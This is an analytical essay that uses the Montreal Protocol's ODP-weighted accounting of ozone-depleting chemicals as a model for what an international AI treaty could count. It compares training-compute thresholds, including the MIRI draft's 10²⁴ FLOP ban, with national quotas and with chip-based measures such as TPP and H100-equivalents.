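# What an AI treaty could count: the ozone treaty's weighted tonnes as a model

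## How the ozone treaty counts what it controls

Any treaty that holds countries to a limit needs a quantity that a government can calculate from records it can obtain and that other governments have some reason to believe. For an international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), the candidates include the computation used to train a model, the specialised chips that perform it, what companies use those chips for, and the measured abilities of the finished models. It is not obvious which of these, if any, would work.

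The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, which 24 countries signed on 16 September 1987, limits the production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, in tonnes weighted by the ozone that each chemical destroys. The treaty now has 198 parties, and human emissions of these chemicals fell by almost 80% between 1987 and 2022, according to *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, a question-and-answer paper hosted by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). In NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the treaty's scientific panel expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Without the weighted accounting, nobody could have told whether a country was keeping its promise, though the accounting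 did not achieve these results by itself.

### Why the limit falls on production

CFCs are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Because they don't burn or corrode and aren't poisonous, manufacturers adopted them for spray cans, refrigerators, car air conditioning, plastic foam and, later, the cleaning of electronic components. Their inertness also makes them damaging, because it lets them persist in the air. Many pollutants are cleared from the lower atmosphere in about a week, mostly by rain, but no natural process there removes CFCs in significant amounts, as Nangle (1989) explains in *Stratospheric Ozone*. They accumulate, with lifetimes of up to 120 years, and gradually rise into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break the molecules and release chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst. It combines with an ozone molecule, breaks it apart, and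 is then free to react with another. Halons, the bromine compounds in many fire extinguishers, release bromine, which is even more destructive. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancers and cataracts and harms crops.

CFCs last so long that winds mix them through the whole atmosphere before they do much damage. A kilogram released in one country therefore does about as much harm as a kilogram released in another, which is why a treaty can add up tonnes from different countries.

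However, CFCs harm the ozone layer when they are emitted, and the Protocol does not limit their emission. A spray can releases its gas at once, while a refrigerator leaks for years and releases the rest when it is scrapped. To measure emissions directly, a government would have to track the gas in millions of homes, cars and buildings. Production is far easier to observe and, in Nangle's account, eventually leads to emission, because CFCs are gases at room temperature and products do not hold them forever.

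The treaty could have had other targets. Nangle recounts that during the negotiations the United States urged a freeze and then deep cuts in *emissions*. According to the record of a 1986 United Nations Environment Programme workshop on CFC control (UNEP, 1986), emission fees could be efficient in theory but were unlikely to be feasible in practice. Controls on particular uses would lead to inefficiency, while limits on total quantity would maintain the incentive to save CFCs in every use.

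American experience supported the point about particular uses. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential spray cans, which cut their use as propellants by about 95%. Propellants had accounted for more than half of national CFC consumption in the early 1970s. But the use of CFCs in foam, refrigeration and solvents kept growing, and by late 1987 total production had passed its pre-1974 level, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (Federal Register, 1987). Nangle puts world production of the two main CFCs in 1986 just short of its 1974 peak. On either figure, growth in the unregulated uses had cancelled most or all of the saving. A limit on the total avoids this weakness because it applies to every use.

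The Protocol counts chemicals when they are manufactured, sometimes decades before they do harm. CFCs made decades ago still sit in old cooling equipment and insulating foam, and NOAA's paper lists releases from these "banks" as one reason why ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine are declining more slowly than scientists projected in 2007. The Protocol's drafters accepted this gap in exchange for a count that inspectors could carry out.

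The treaty counts a chemical only while it is in bulk, i.e. in a tank, drum or cylinder for transport or storage, and not once it is inside a manufactured product. The EPA gave the example of a firm that imported refrigerators containing CFC-12, which had nothing to report, whereas a firm that imported the same chemical in bulk did. If the country that built the refrigerators is a party to the treaty, the gas inside them counts as that country's consumption. Chemicals therefore need to be measured only at chemical plants and customs posts.

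### From tonnes to a calculated level

Not all of these chemicals are equally harmful, and a plain sum of tonnes would treat a weak one like a strong one. The Protocol corrects for this with the ozone-depletion potential (ODP), which OzonAction's *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants* (2016), a fact sheet from the UNEP branch of that name, defines as a ratio:

ODP of a substance = global ozone loss due to a given mass of the substance ÷ global ozone loss due to the same mass of CFC-11

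CFC-11 has an ODP of 1 by definition. Each half of the ratio measures total ozone loss over time, so the ODP reflects how much chlorine or bromine a molecule carries, how much of it reaches the stratosphere, and how effectively it destroys ozone there. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry later used as substitutes, contain hydrogen. This makes them reactive in the lower atmosphere, so most of their chlorine never reaches the stratosphere. The treaty gives HCFC-22 an ODP of 0.055.

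Scientists calculate ODPs by different methods and revise them as knowledge improves, so at any moment several values for the same substance are in circulation. For accounting purposes the treaty ignores this. Its annexes contain one agreed weight per substance, which stays in force until the parties decide to change it. The eight chemicals of the original 1987 list appear in Annex A of the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) as follows:

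| ODP | CFCs (Group I) | Halons (Group II) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | | halon-1301 |
| 6 | | halon-2402 |
| 3 | | halon-1211 |
| 1 | CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 | |
| 0.8 | CFC-113 | |
| 0.6 | CFC-115 | |

The drafters provided a number to multiply by even where there was too little scientific evidence for a single figure. For many of the less common HCFCs, which were added to the list later, Annex C gives only a range, such as 0.01 to 0.04 for HCFC-121, and a rule that the highest value applies.

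Two of the treaty's articles set out the calculation. UNEP's *Article 1*, in the version now in force, defines the terms. "Production" is the amount a country makes, minus the amount it destroys by technologies the parties have approved, minus the amount used entirely as feedstock to make other chemicals. The factory consumes the feedstock, so apart from leaks it never reaches the air. Recycled material does not count as production either, because it was counted when it was new. These rules seem meant to count each kilogram that could end up in the atmosphere once, and to count nothing else.

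The 1987 wording of UNEP's *Article 1* defined production as the amount made minus the amount destroyed, with no deduction for feedstock. The parties added that deduction three years later, through UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*. In December 1987 the EPA was already asking American producers how much of their output had gone into other chemicals, and it said the purpose was to avoid double-counting.

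"Consumption" is production plus imports minus exports. The word is slightly misleading, because the formula measures the supply that becomes available inside a country, whether or not anybody uses it. A tonne that sits unopened in a warehouse counts as consumed in the year the country made or imported it. The great advantage of measuring supply is that officials can calculate it without asking users.

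UNEP's *Article 3* then turns tonnes into what the treaty calls "calculated levels". For each substance, a country multiplies its annual production by the ODP. It adds up the results within each group of substances. It does the same for imports and for exports, and combines the three totals:

Calculated production of a group = sum of (ODP × production) over the substances in the group

Calculated consumption = calculated production + calculated imports − calculated exports

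Suppose that a country makes 1,050 tonnes of CFC-11 and destroys 50 of them. It also makes 650 tonnes of CFC-113, of which 150 serve as feedstock. It imports 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and exports 200 tonnes of CFC-113. The accounts for the year are:

| | CFC-11 | CFC-113 | Group I total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made (tonnes) | 1,050 | 650 | |
| Minus destroyed (tonnes) | 50 | 0 | |
| Minus feedstock (tonnes) | 0 | 150 | |
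| Production (tonnes) | 1,000 | 500 | |
| ODP | 1.0 | 0.8 | |
| Calculated production (ODP-tonnes) | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| Plus imports (ODP-tonnes) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Minus exports (ODP-tonnes) | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Calculated consumption (ODP-tonnes) | 1,100 | 240 | 1,340 |

The country's production is 1,400 ODP-tonnes and its consumption is 1,340. The treaty limits each to a percentage of the country's own level in a past year, which is 1986 for the first CFCs.

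The treaty limits both production and consumption because either limit alone would leave a gap. With a limit only on consumption, a country could make as much as it could sell abroad, since exports are subtracted from its total. A limit only on production would not restrain demand in countries that make no CFCs and buy all they need. Across all the parties, total production equals total consumption, because one party's exports are another's imports. Exports to countries outside the treaty would make the totals differ, so since 1993 Article 3 has barred exporters from subtracting those sales from their consumption.

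Governments report plain metric tonnes of each substance within nine months of the end of the year, and the treaty's secretariat converts these into ODP-tonnes and calculates the official totals, as OzonAction describes. A country therefore cannot choose favourable weights. Governments list feedstock and destroyed amounts on separate lines, so the secretariat can see the deductions they claim.

### Trading within a group, but not between groups

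The limit applies to the group total, not to each chemical. Nangle stresses that a party may therefore produce any combination of Group I substances as long as the weighted sum stays within the limit. The country in the example could cut its CFC-11 from 1,000 to 600 tonnes and raise its CFC-113 from 500 to 1,000. The calculated level would still be 1,400 ODP-tonnes (600 × 1.0 plus 1,000 × 0.8), although the physical tonnage would have grown from 1,500 to 1,600. An electronics industry that needs CFC-113 as a solvent can thus keep using it while foam makers give up CFC-11, without diplomats having to decide which of the two matters more.

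Countries can trade one substance for another only within a group. Halons have their own total and their own ceiling, so a country cannot offset extra halon with a cut in CFCs, or the other way round. This rule is a little surprising, because by the treaty's own weights, 100 tonnes of halon-1301 and 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 do equal damage. If those weights are right, a swap between them should leave the ozone layer no worse off, and the reason for forbidding it is not obvious.

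The timetable partly explains why the treaty counts CFCs and halons separately. The 1987 text froze CFCs from mid-1989, then cut them to 80% of the 1986 level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. It only froze halons, from 1992. NOAA's paper lists three considerations behind the schedules: how destructive the substances in a group are, whether suitable substitutes exist, and how the controls would affect developing countries. Only the first is about ozone. With a single pooled total, a country could have met its CFC obligation by cutting a small tonnage of halons instead, which would have made the separate schedules pointless.

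Separate groups also keep errors from spreading. A mistake in a halon's weight distorts the halon total but doesn't allow more CFCs. This protection has been useful, because the treaty uses a weight of 10 for halon-1301 and the scientific estimate has since risen to about 15. No drafter appears to have given this as a reason for separating the groups.

The ozone treaty therefore uses several figures for each country, with no single total for its contribution to the problem, although people often describe the treaty as resting on one number. In 1987 each country had to account for two groups of substances, with a production figure and a consumption figure for each. The annexes now list eleven groups. One annex contains gases that hardly affect ozone, which the treaty weights by their effect on the climate instead.

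### Four properties of a workable count

Four properties that stand out from the texts of the treaty and the first American rules seem to explain why this number was usable, though neither text lists reasons. Any candidate measure for an AI treaty can be checked for the same properties.

Few firms produced the listed chemicals. When the EPA set out to collect the American figures for 1986, it believed that only seven firms in the country made them and that fewer than 20 firms or individuals had imported or exported them in bulk. DuPont alone made roughly half of American CFCs in the mid-1980s, according to MIT Technology Review's *Sustainable Energy*. With so few firms, the agency could be demanding. It gave them 30 days to report, threatened fines of up to $25,000 a day, and warned that a firm that failed to report its 1986 activity might lose its claim to a share of future production rights.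 The last threat was arguably the most effective, since it gave each company a commercial reason to report. Production need not stay this concentrated, or be equally concentrated everywhere. By the late 1980s Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan, Mexico, Venezuela and Argentina were also making CFCs, mainly for their home markets.

A count also needs a measurable stage, a point that all of the controlled material passes through and where somebody can weigh it. For CFCs this was the stage between the plant and the first industrial customer. Firms already kept many of the records the EPA asked for, including production logs, customs entry numbers and shippers' export declarations, for their own reasons. The amount measured at this stage also has to be reliably related to the harm. For CFCs it is, because bulk CFC that nobody destroys or converts ends up in the air. Scientists can also check what governments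 report by deriving emissions from monitoring stations' measurements of how much of each gas the atmosphere contains.

Each substance has a published weight, its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which allows quantities of different chemicals to be added into one total. The ODP depends on the substance, not on who owns it, so a kilogram of CFC-12 counts the same in a Japanese car as in an Egyptian refrigerator, and no one needs to inquire into intentions. The ODP is also a ratio to a reference chemical, CFC-11, so the parties could agree that a tonne of CFC-115 counts for six-tenths as much as a tonne of CFC-11 without agreeing on how much ozone either destroys, let alone how many cancers would follow.

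Finally, the treaty adds up the ODP-tonnes for each country. It binds governments but lets them choose how to comply. The EPA proposed to give tradable quotas to the firms that had produced or imported the chemicals in 1986, and it invited comment on fees and auctions as alternatives; another government might have preferred to ban particular uses. These choices did not affect the international count. Two parties may also transfer production allowances between them, provided that their combined total for the group of chemicals stays within their combined limit and they notify the secretariat. National totals make such transfers simple, because the parties only have to agree on a number of ODP-tonnes.

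These properties made the count workable, but a workable count was not enough to make the treaty succeed. The Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and chemical companies found substitutes to sell. A country with no replacement for its refrigerants would have had strong reasons to leave, even if its accounts were perfect.

### Operations, chips, training and use

The closest AI equivalent of a tonne is an arithmetic operation. The systems at issue, such as the models behind chatbots, are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer gives the network examples (mostly text), compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Each step consists of floating-point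 operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to produce it.

A rule of thumb gives the size of that total for the main phase of training:

Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out and apply the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens thus needs roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a six followed by 24 zeros. (Some models activate only part of their parameters for each token, in which case only the active part enters the formula.)

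FLOP is an amount, like tonnes, while FLOP per second is a rate, like tonnes per year, and describes what a chip can do. Training runs of this size rely on specialised AI chips, which carry out many operations in parallel and are installed by the thousand in data centres. The H100, which the American company NVIDIA introduced in 2022, often serves as the yardstick. It can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers, so a count of operations means little unless the precision is also given. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If 10,000 H100s achieve 40% of their 16-bit maximum, the run in the example takes about 17 days.

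A chip is therefore closer to a chemical plant than to a chemical. It has a capacity, and its output depends on how long and how hard its owner runs it. Unlike a plant's output, though, a chip's operations can't be stored and measured again, which matters for a treaty. A second inspector can weigh a tank of CFC-11 after the first has left, but an operation is over within a fraction of a nanosecond, leaving only the finished model, a record in the data centre's logs and an entry on the electricity bill.

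Training a model is also distinct from running it, which engineers call inference. To answer a user's question, the network keeps its parameters fixed and performs about two operations per parameter per token. For the model above, this comes to 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, a trivial amount next to the training run. But if 100 million people each receive 1,000 tokens a day, running the model uses as much computation in 300 days as training it did.

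The same chips can train and run models, and the line between the two has become less clear. After the main phase of training, developers usually let a model attempt many problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed, so much of this later training consists of running the model. Many recent models also give better answers when they use more computation on each question. A limit on training compute would not restrict that computation, whereas a limit on the number of chips would restrict the total available for both training and answering questions.

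## The case for limiting training compute

Drafters of AI treaties have set numerical limits on training compute more often than on anything else. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements on AI. Four contain numerical limits, and all four cap the FLOP used in a single training run. The caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand, so their supporters agree far more on the measure than on the level of the limit.

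### Why supporters choose it

Most supporters of a compute limit would rather limit what AI systems can do. But nobody can confidently predict what a large model will be capable of before it is trained, and testing it afterwards may be too late, because thieves may already have copied it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) accepts compute as a stand-in for this reason. A developer has to choose the number of parameters and training tokens before training starts, and those two figures give a good estimate of the total FLOP.

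*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case, stressing that counting a run's FLOP costs little and that outsiders can check the count. An A100, the NVIDIA chip that preceded the H100, can execute at most about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Anyone who knows how many chips a company used and for how long can therefore put an upper bound on the FLOP in its training run without seeing its data or code. A cloud provider knows how many chips it rented out and for how long. Runs that use more FLOP also cost more, so a high limit would not affect students and small firms.

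A limit on training FLOP makes sense because FLOP is related to ability. Researchers have found scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls steadily as training compute rises, and lower error has tended to bring broader abilities. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) as to train GPT-2 (2 × 10²¹). Perhaps the best argument for the limit is Heim and Koessler's point that a developer who gets under it by using less compute, with the same methods, ends up with a weaker model. The obvious way to avoid the rule therefore also serves its purpose. Better methods weaken this link, though Heim and Koessler expect that to happen gradually.

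Large runs also need scarce hardware. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. International rules could therefore focus on five to ten developers. The United States had about that many CFC producers in 1987, although Belfield's own model is the nuclear regime.

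### Thresholds that trigger duties

Lawmakers have accepted much of this argument, but they have used compute thresholds to impose duties on developers, not to limit how much compute they may use. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

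Both thresholds also relied on figures supplied by developers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither jurisdiction had set up an independent technical way to check whether a company had reported its compute correctly or disclosed all its runs. Self-reporting may be tolerable for a domestic filing duty, but rival governments are unlikely to accept it from each other.

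Heim and Koessler approve of the modest role the law gives compute. They call it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they want regulators to use it as a first filter, then test the model to decide which safeguards it needs. They would allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, as long as regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes the same position. So the most careful advocates of counting compute mostly don't argue for a ban based on it.

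The case for a ban also assumes that a single model over the limit could do irreversible harm. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023) sets out a draft treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil based on this premise. The draft prohibits systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires regulation above 10²¹, and has governments meet at least once a year to review the upper limit, but it gives little detail on how to count compute.

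### The MIRI draft

A much more detailed text followed in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps the same limits:

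| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |

By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with one billion parameters reaches the first threshold, 10²² FLOP, after about 1.7 trillion training tokens, and one with 30 billion parameters reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after about 5.5 trillion. MIRI estimates that a run of the larger size costs around a million dollars.

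In the monitored band, a government has to submit the code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP before the run begins. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was less strict. It had an international agency review each run, and if the agency did not respond within 30 days, that counted as consent.

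The counting rule deals with the problem of precision, i.e. that a chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers. The draft tells governments to make two calculations and report the larger:

Counted FLOP = the higher of (operations in the format used) and (the equivalent in 16-bit operations)

The draft doesn't specify how to calculate the 16-bit equivalent. If it scales with bit length, as the draft's rating for chips does, one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit operations and one 8-bit operation equals half of one. A run of 8 × 10²³ operations in 8-bit arithmetic would have a 16-bit equivalent of 4 × 10²³, but the developer must report the larger figure, 8 × 10²³. A run of 6 × 10²³ operations in 32-bit arithmetic would have an equivalent of 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit. Many developers have switched to shorter numbers to save money, but operations on numbers shorter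 than 16 bits would still count in full. The Montreal Protocol also applies the highest value when it gives a range of ODPs for a substance. The similarity is probably accidental, since Scher and colleagues cite the Protocol as a precedent for domestic legislation and take their precedents for numerical caps from arms control.

The start and end of a run are harder to define. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters by learning or search methods. That covers the main phase (pre-training), fine-tuning on narrower material, reinforcement learning, and large searches for good settings if they update parameters. It excludes running a finished model, and seems to exclude work that improves the training data without changing the parameters.

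Suppose a company trains a large model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, has it write practice material, and trains a smaller model on that material with 3 × 10²³. Under a literal reading of the draft, these are two separate runs, both below the ban's limit. Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would count the training of both models toward the smaller one, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁴, which would break a limit of 10²⁴ (Aguirre's own is 10²⁷). *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer spends on the way to the final system, to close this sort of loophole. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because different firms may fine-tune a model many times and nobody wants to measure it again after each change. They also observed that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The second reason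 has weakened as developers have come to rely on large-scale reinforcement learning. For a ban, the broader count looks safer, but it would require tracing where every model's training data came from.

The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP because of models already in circulation. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone could download the parameters that developers had published for many of them. Scher and colleagues concede that no treaty could stop people from using these models, but they think one could stop people from improving them substantially. The draft therefore classes any new training of an old model as post-training and caps each such run at a tenth of the general limit.

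### Why the ban starts at 10²⁴

The draft's upper limit would have ruled out several models near the leading edge in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. MIRI counted about 30 models that had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues did not think any of these models were dangerous in the sense that concerned them.

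MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why it nevertheless set the thresholds lower. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or a system that could do AI research by itself. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it makes sense to brake. MIRI also thought that the best models of 2025 might be close to some dangerous abilities, and noted that companies had admitted they could no longer rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons.

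Another reason was delay, since MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later. It cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10²⁴ in 2025, which is more than DeepSeek or OpenAI had used for any of the three models above. Most of the apparent safety margin could therefore be gone by the time the treaty took effect. MIRI added that recent progress looked even faster. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this erosion, but only after the treaty takes effect.

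The lower limit has a more practical basis. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored, need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of the chips' maximum speed. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to cross 10²² by accident, and a cheat with a small hidden cluster would need an implausibly long time to reach the banned level.

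The case for limiting training compute is much stronger than the case for any particular limit. MIRI openly calls its limit of 10²⁴ a gamble that this much compute is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins. Aguirre's limit is a thousand times higher, and no experiment could show which is right without running the risk that both are meant to prevent.

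### A limit on each run, or on the total

Each of these ceilings applies to a single training run. The MIRI draft sets no limit on a country's total training compute. This is a fundamental difference from the ozone treaty, which counts a country's total CFCs for the year, regardless of the size of each batch.

Existing chips could do a large amount of training without exceeding a per-run limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025 and used roughly half of that capacity for research and training. If that half ran all year at 40% of its 16-bit maximum, it would perform about 10²⁸ FLOP, enough for more than 10,000 runs just under the MIRI ban. Worldwide capacity was above 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, or enough for nearly 200,000 such runs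 a year. American or Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve these runs, but the draft gives no number at which they should start refusing, and they would have no say over runs below 10²² FLOP.

Whether it is a defect to limit each training run rather than the total depends on the harm. Ozone loss accumulates. Limiting each refrigerator to a kilogram of CFC would have done almost nothing for the ozone layer, because manufacturers could have kept making more refrigerators. Scher and colleagues fear that one sufficiently capable model would be enough to cause a catastrophe that a thousand weaker ones together would not. If they are right, the size of the largest run matters much more than the total, and a limit on each run is the natural choice.

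But a per-run limit has to be set at the right level, and nobody knows what that level is. The Montreal Protocol's drafters didn't need to find a safe tonnage, because every cut helped a little. They started from what each country had produced in 1986 and reduced it in steps. A ceiling on training runs may give no protection if it is above the point where models become dangerous, and if it is far below that point, it rules out useful models for no benefit.

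The arms-control treaties that Scher and colleagues cite include limits on individual items and limits on totals. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep every underground nuclear test below 150 kilotons, but they did not limit the number of tests. START, in 1991, limited each side to a total of 6,000 deployed warheads. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used both kinds of limit, capping each new battleship at 35,000 tons and each navy's total tonnage, which for Britain and the United States was 525,000 tons each.

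### What a national quota would add, and cost

The counterpart of an ODP-tonne limit would be an annual quota:

National total = sum of the FLOP of all training runs in the country during the year

None of the thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten list takes this form. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention quotas on compute use as one kind of rule a treaty might contain, but don't work one out. The closest developed idea applies to companies. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests that a regulator cap the total compute for high-stakes runs in a given period and let developers trade permits for it. A developer with good safeguards would need fewer permits per FLOP than a careless one. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) models a similar market and proves that, on its assumptions,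 a rational company would use fewer FLOP than without the scheme, though its main aim is efficiency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal that also uses a yearly total, but only to decide which developers to regulate, namely those whose annual spending on research or compute passes a certain amount.

A quota would limit the overall pace of experimentation. Developers use thousands of small runs to learn which methods work, and what they learn reduces the compute needed for the next large model. A per-run limit doesn't restrict these small runs, so the MIRI draft has to rely on restricting the research itself. A quota would also remove one reason to split a large run, since ten pieces would use as much of the quota as the whole. Governments could tighten the quota by percentages, as they did with CFCs, and transfer parts of it to one another.

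On its own, however, an annual quota would be a poor defence against the danger MIRI has in mind. If a country whose developers perform 10²⁸ FLOP of training a year agreed to halve that, it could still spend the entire remaining quota on one run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 250 times the size of GPT-4's and 5,000 times the MIRI limit. To prevent runs above 10²⁴ FLOP by quota alone, the parties would have to limit each country to 10²⁴ FLOP a year, which would end nearly all large-scale training. The freedom to divide the total as one likes did no harm with CFCs, but it is the main weakness of a quota for large training runs. A quota would therefore make sense only on top of a per-run limit, as in the naval treaty.

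A quota on training compute would also need much better bookkeeping than a threshold. Heim and Koessler say that the exact method of measuring a run hardly matters for a threshold, because the compute of the largest runs has been growing about fourfold each year. An error of 20% changes the treatment of very few models. In a quota that falls by 10% a year, the same error would hide two years of cuts. Governments would have to record small runs as well, or exempt them, in which case developers would move their work below the exemption limit. They would need a rule for a French company that trains a model in a data centre in Norway, much as the Montreal Protocol needed separate totals for production and consumption. They would also have to agree on national shares while the quantities were changing fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of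 AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, so a baseline set one year later could be three times as generous.

Work other than training would be the hardest to account for, because it runs on the same chips. To verify that a country had stayed within its training quota, inspectors would have to know how nearly all of its AI chips had been used throughout the year, including those that had never trained anything. A government willing to accept that much inspection might reasonably ask whether counting the chips would be simpler.

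## The case for counting chips

Chips are much easier to inspect than operations. A chip has a serial number and draws power (about 700 watts for an H100), and somebody has to buy it, ship it and plug it in. Chips are also the closest match to tonnes of CFC among the things an AI treaty could count, because a few firms make them and they cross borders on the way to users. Scher and colleagues take their precedents for tracking chips from nuclear inspection and arms control, not the ozone treaty, but much of what they propose would fit that treaty's accounting.

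The supply chain they describe is even narrower than the one for CFCs. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can make most of the AI chips now on sale. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could tell these chips from phone processors by their large memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. There are also few buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

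This concentration may not last. China is building its own supply chain, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the period when so few firms make advanced chips is ending.

### One unit for many chips

Chips differ too much in speed for a treaty to count them one by one. In the third quarter of 2026 the American company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it produces for Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, but their total computing capacity was twice as high because the newer models are faster. The 800,000 TPUs had about as much computing capacity as 2 million H100s.

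The MIRI draft therefore gives each chip a weight, its total processing performance (TPP), a rating that American export controls also use:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the numbers multiplied

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network requires. A step counts as two operations, hence the factor of two. The draft uses the speed on ordinary data and ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for data with many zeros. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second (990 TFLOP/s), or 495 trillion steps:

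TPP of an H100 = 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840

One H100-equivalent is thus 15,840 TPP. The formula includes bit length so that the number format doesn't change the rating. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 performs twice as many steps, each with half the weight, so the result is again 15,840.

TPP works much like an ODP. It is a property of the chip, regardless of who owns it, and anyone can calculate it from a data sheet. However, the draft defines an H100-equivalent as either 990 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic or 15,840 TPP, and the two definitions can give different counts. For example, a chip could match the H100 at 16 bits but perform 6,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Its TPP at 4 bits would be 24,000, so it would count as one H100 under the first definition and about 1.5 under the second. A rule that the highest value applies would resolve the conflict.

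### New chips or installed chips

A treaty could limit the chips that a country adds each year (a flow) or the chips it has installed (a stock). The Protocol's formula for consumption translates directly into the flow, and one more line gives the stock:

Chips added = chips made + chips imported − chips exported

Stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + chips added − chips destroyed

Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. It makes 100,000, imports 500,000, exports 50,000 and destroys 150,000. It has added 550,000 and ends the year with 1,400,000. Under the Protocol, governments subtract destroyed chemicals from production, because a CFC that never reaches the air does no harm. Destroying a five-year-old chip doesn't undo five years of computing, so it makes more sense to deduct destroyed chips from the stock than from the year's additions.

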